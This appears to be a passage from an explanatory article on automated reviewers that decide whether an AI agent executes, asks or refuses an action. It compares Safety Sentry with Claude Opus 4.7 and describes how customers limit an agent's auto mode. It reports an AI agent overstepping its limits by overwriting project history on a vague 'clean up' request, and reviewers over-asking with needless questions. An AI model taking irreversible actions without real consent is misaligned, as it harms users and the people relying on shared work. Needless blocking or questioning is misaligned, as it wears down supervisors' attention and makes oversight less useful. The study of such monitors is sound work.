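Suppose the reviewer gives 0.60 to executing, 0.30 to asking and 0.10 to refusing. The ratio of executing to executing plus asking is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. The agent would go ahead in a customer-support ticketing system, where the best threshold τ was 0.38, but would ask first in a password store, where it was 0.78. An operator can therefore make the reviewer more cautious by raising τ, without retraining it, but has to find a suitable value by trial.

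Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 actions, many from agents using real office software filled with invented data. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The table compares Safety Sentry with Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the general models they tested.

| Reviewer and test | Correct choices | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
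|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, familiar services | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same services | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry, new email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, new email service | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Part of Safety Sentry's lead over Claude on familiar services comes from training. Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of actions labelled according to the researchers' own scheme, while Claude was given only written instructions. On an email service absent from the training data, the lead shrank from 18 points to less than 5, and Safety Sentry asked more needless questions than Claude.

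An over-asking rate of 5% is also less impressive in ordinary work than in the test, where a third of the actions called for a question. If only 10 actions in 1,000 called for one and the rest were harmless, Safety Sentry would ask roughly 50 needless questions and 9 or 10 useful ones. At its over-asking rate for the new email service, it would ask 163 needless questions, and the supervisor might soon stop reading them.

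Safety Sentry can also read a note about the user's preferences, including a standing permission for routine work. When such a note changed the right choice, Safety Sentry chose correctly 87.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Supervisors can therefore give standing permissions in ordinary language, but Safety Sentry got about one in eight of these cases wrong, so it shouldn't be the only protection against an irreversible mistake.

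### Preferences a reviewer cannot supply

An automated reviewer can detect that a deletion is dangerous without being able to tell whether the supervisor wants it. Anthropic examined the harmful actions its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct such mistakes by changing the classifier's instructions, but none of the changes improved its results overall.

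Blocking an action doesn't reveal what the user wanted. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a program), the classifier should stop it from deleting the shared copies. The agent still doesn't know whether the user meant only the copies on their own computer. It can choose the safer reading, but only the user can confirm it.

Many wrong guesses don't look dangerous enough to block. In the coding task, a wrong date format or a missing invoice feature would usually result from edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Even with a perfect risk reviewer, an agent that never asked would lose 135 minutes on average. Safety Sentry can detect some missing preferences and write questions about them, but the supervisor still has to answer.

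Some customers in Vorwerck's account keep control where a mistake would affect other people. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, because a message could pass the classifier as harmless and still not be worded the way he would want.
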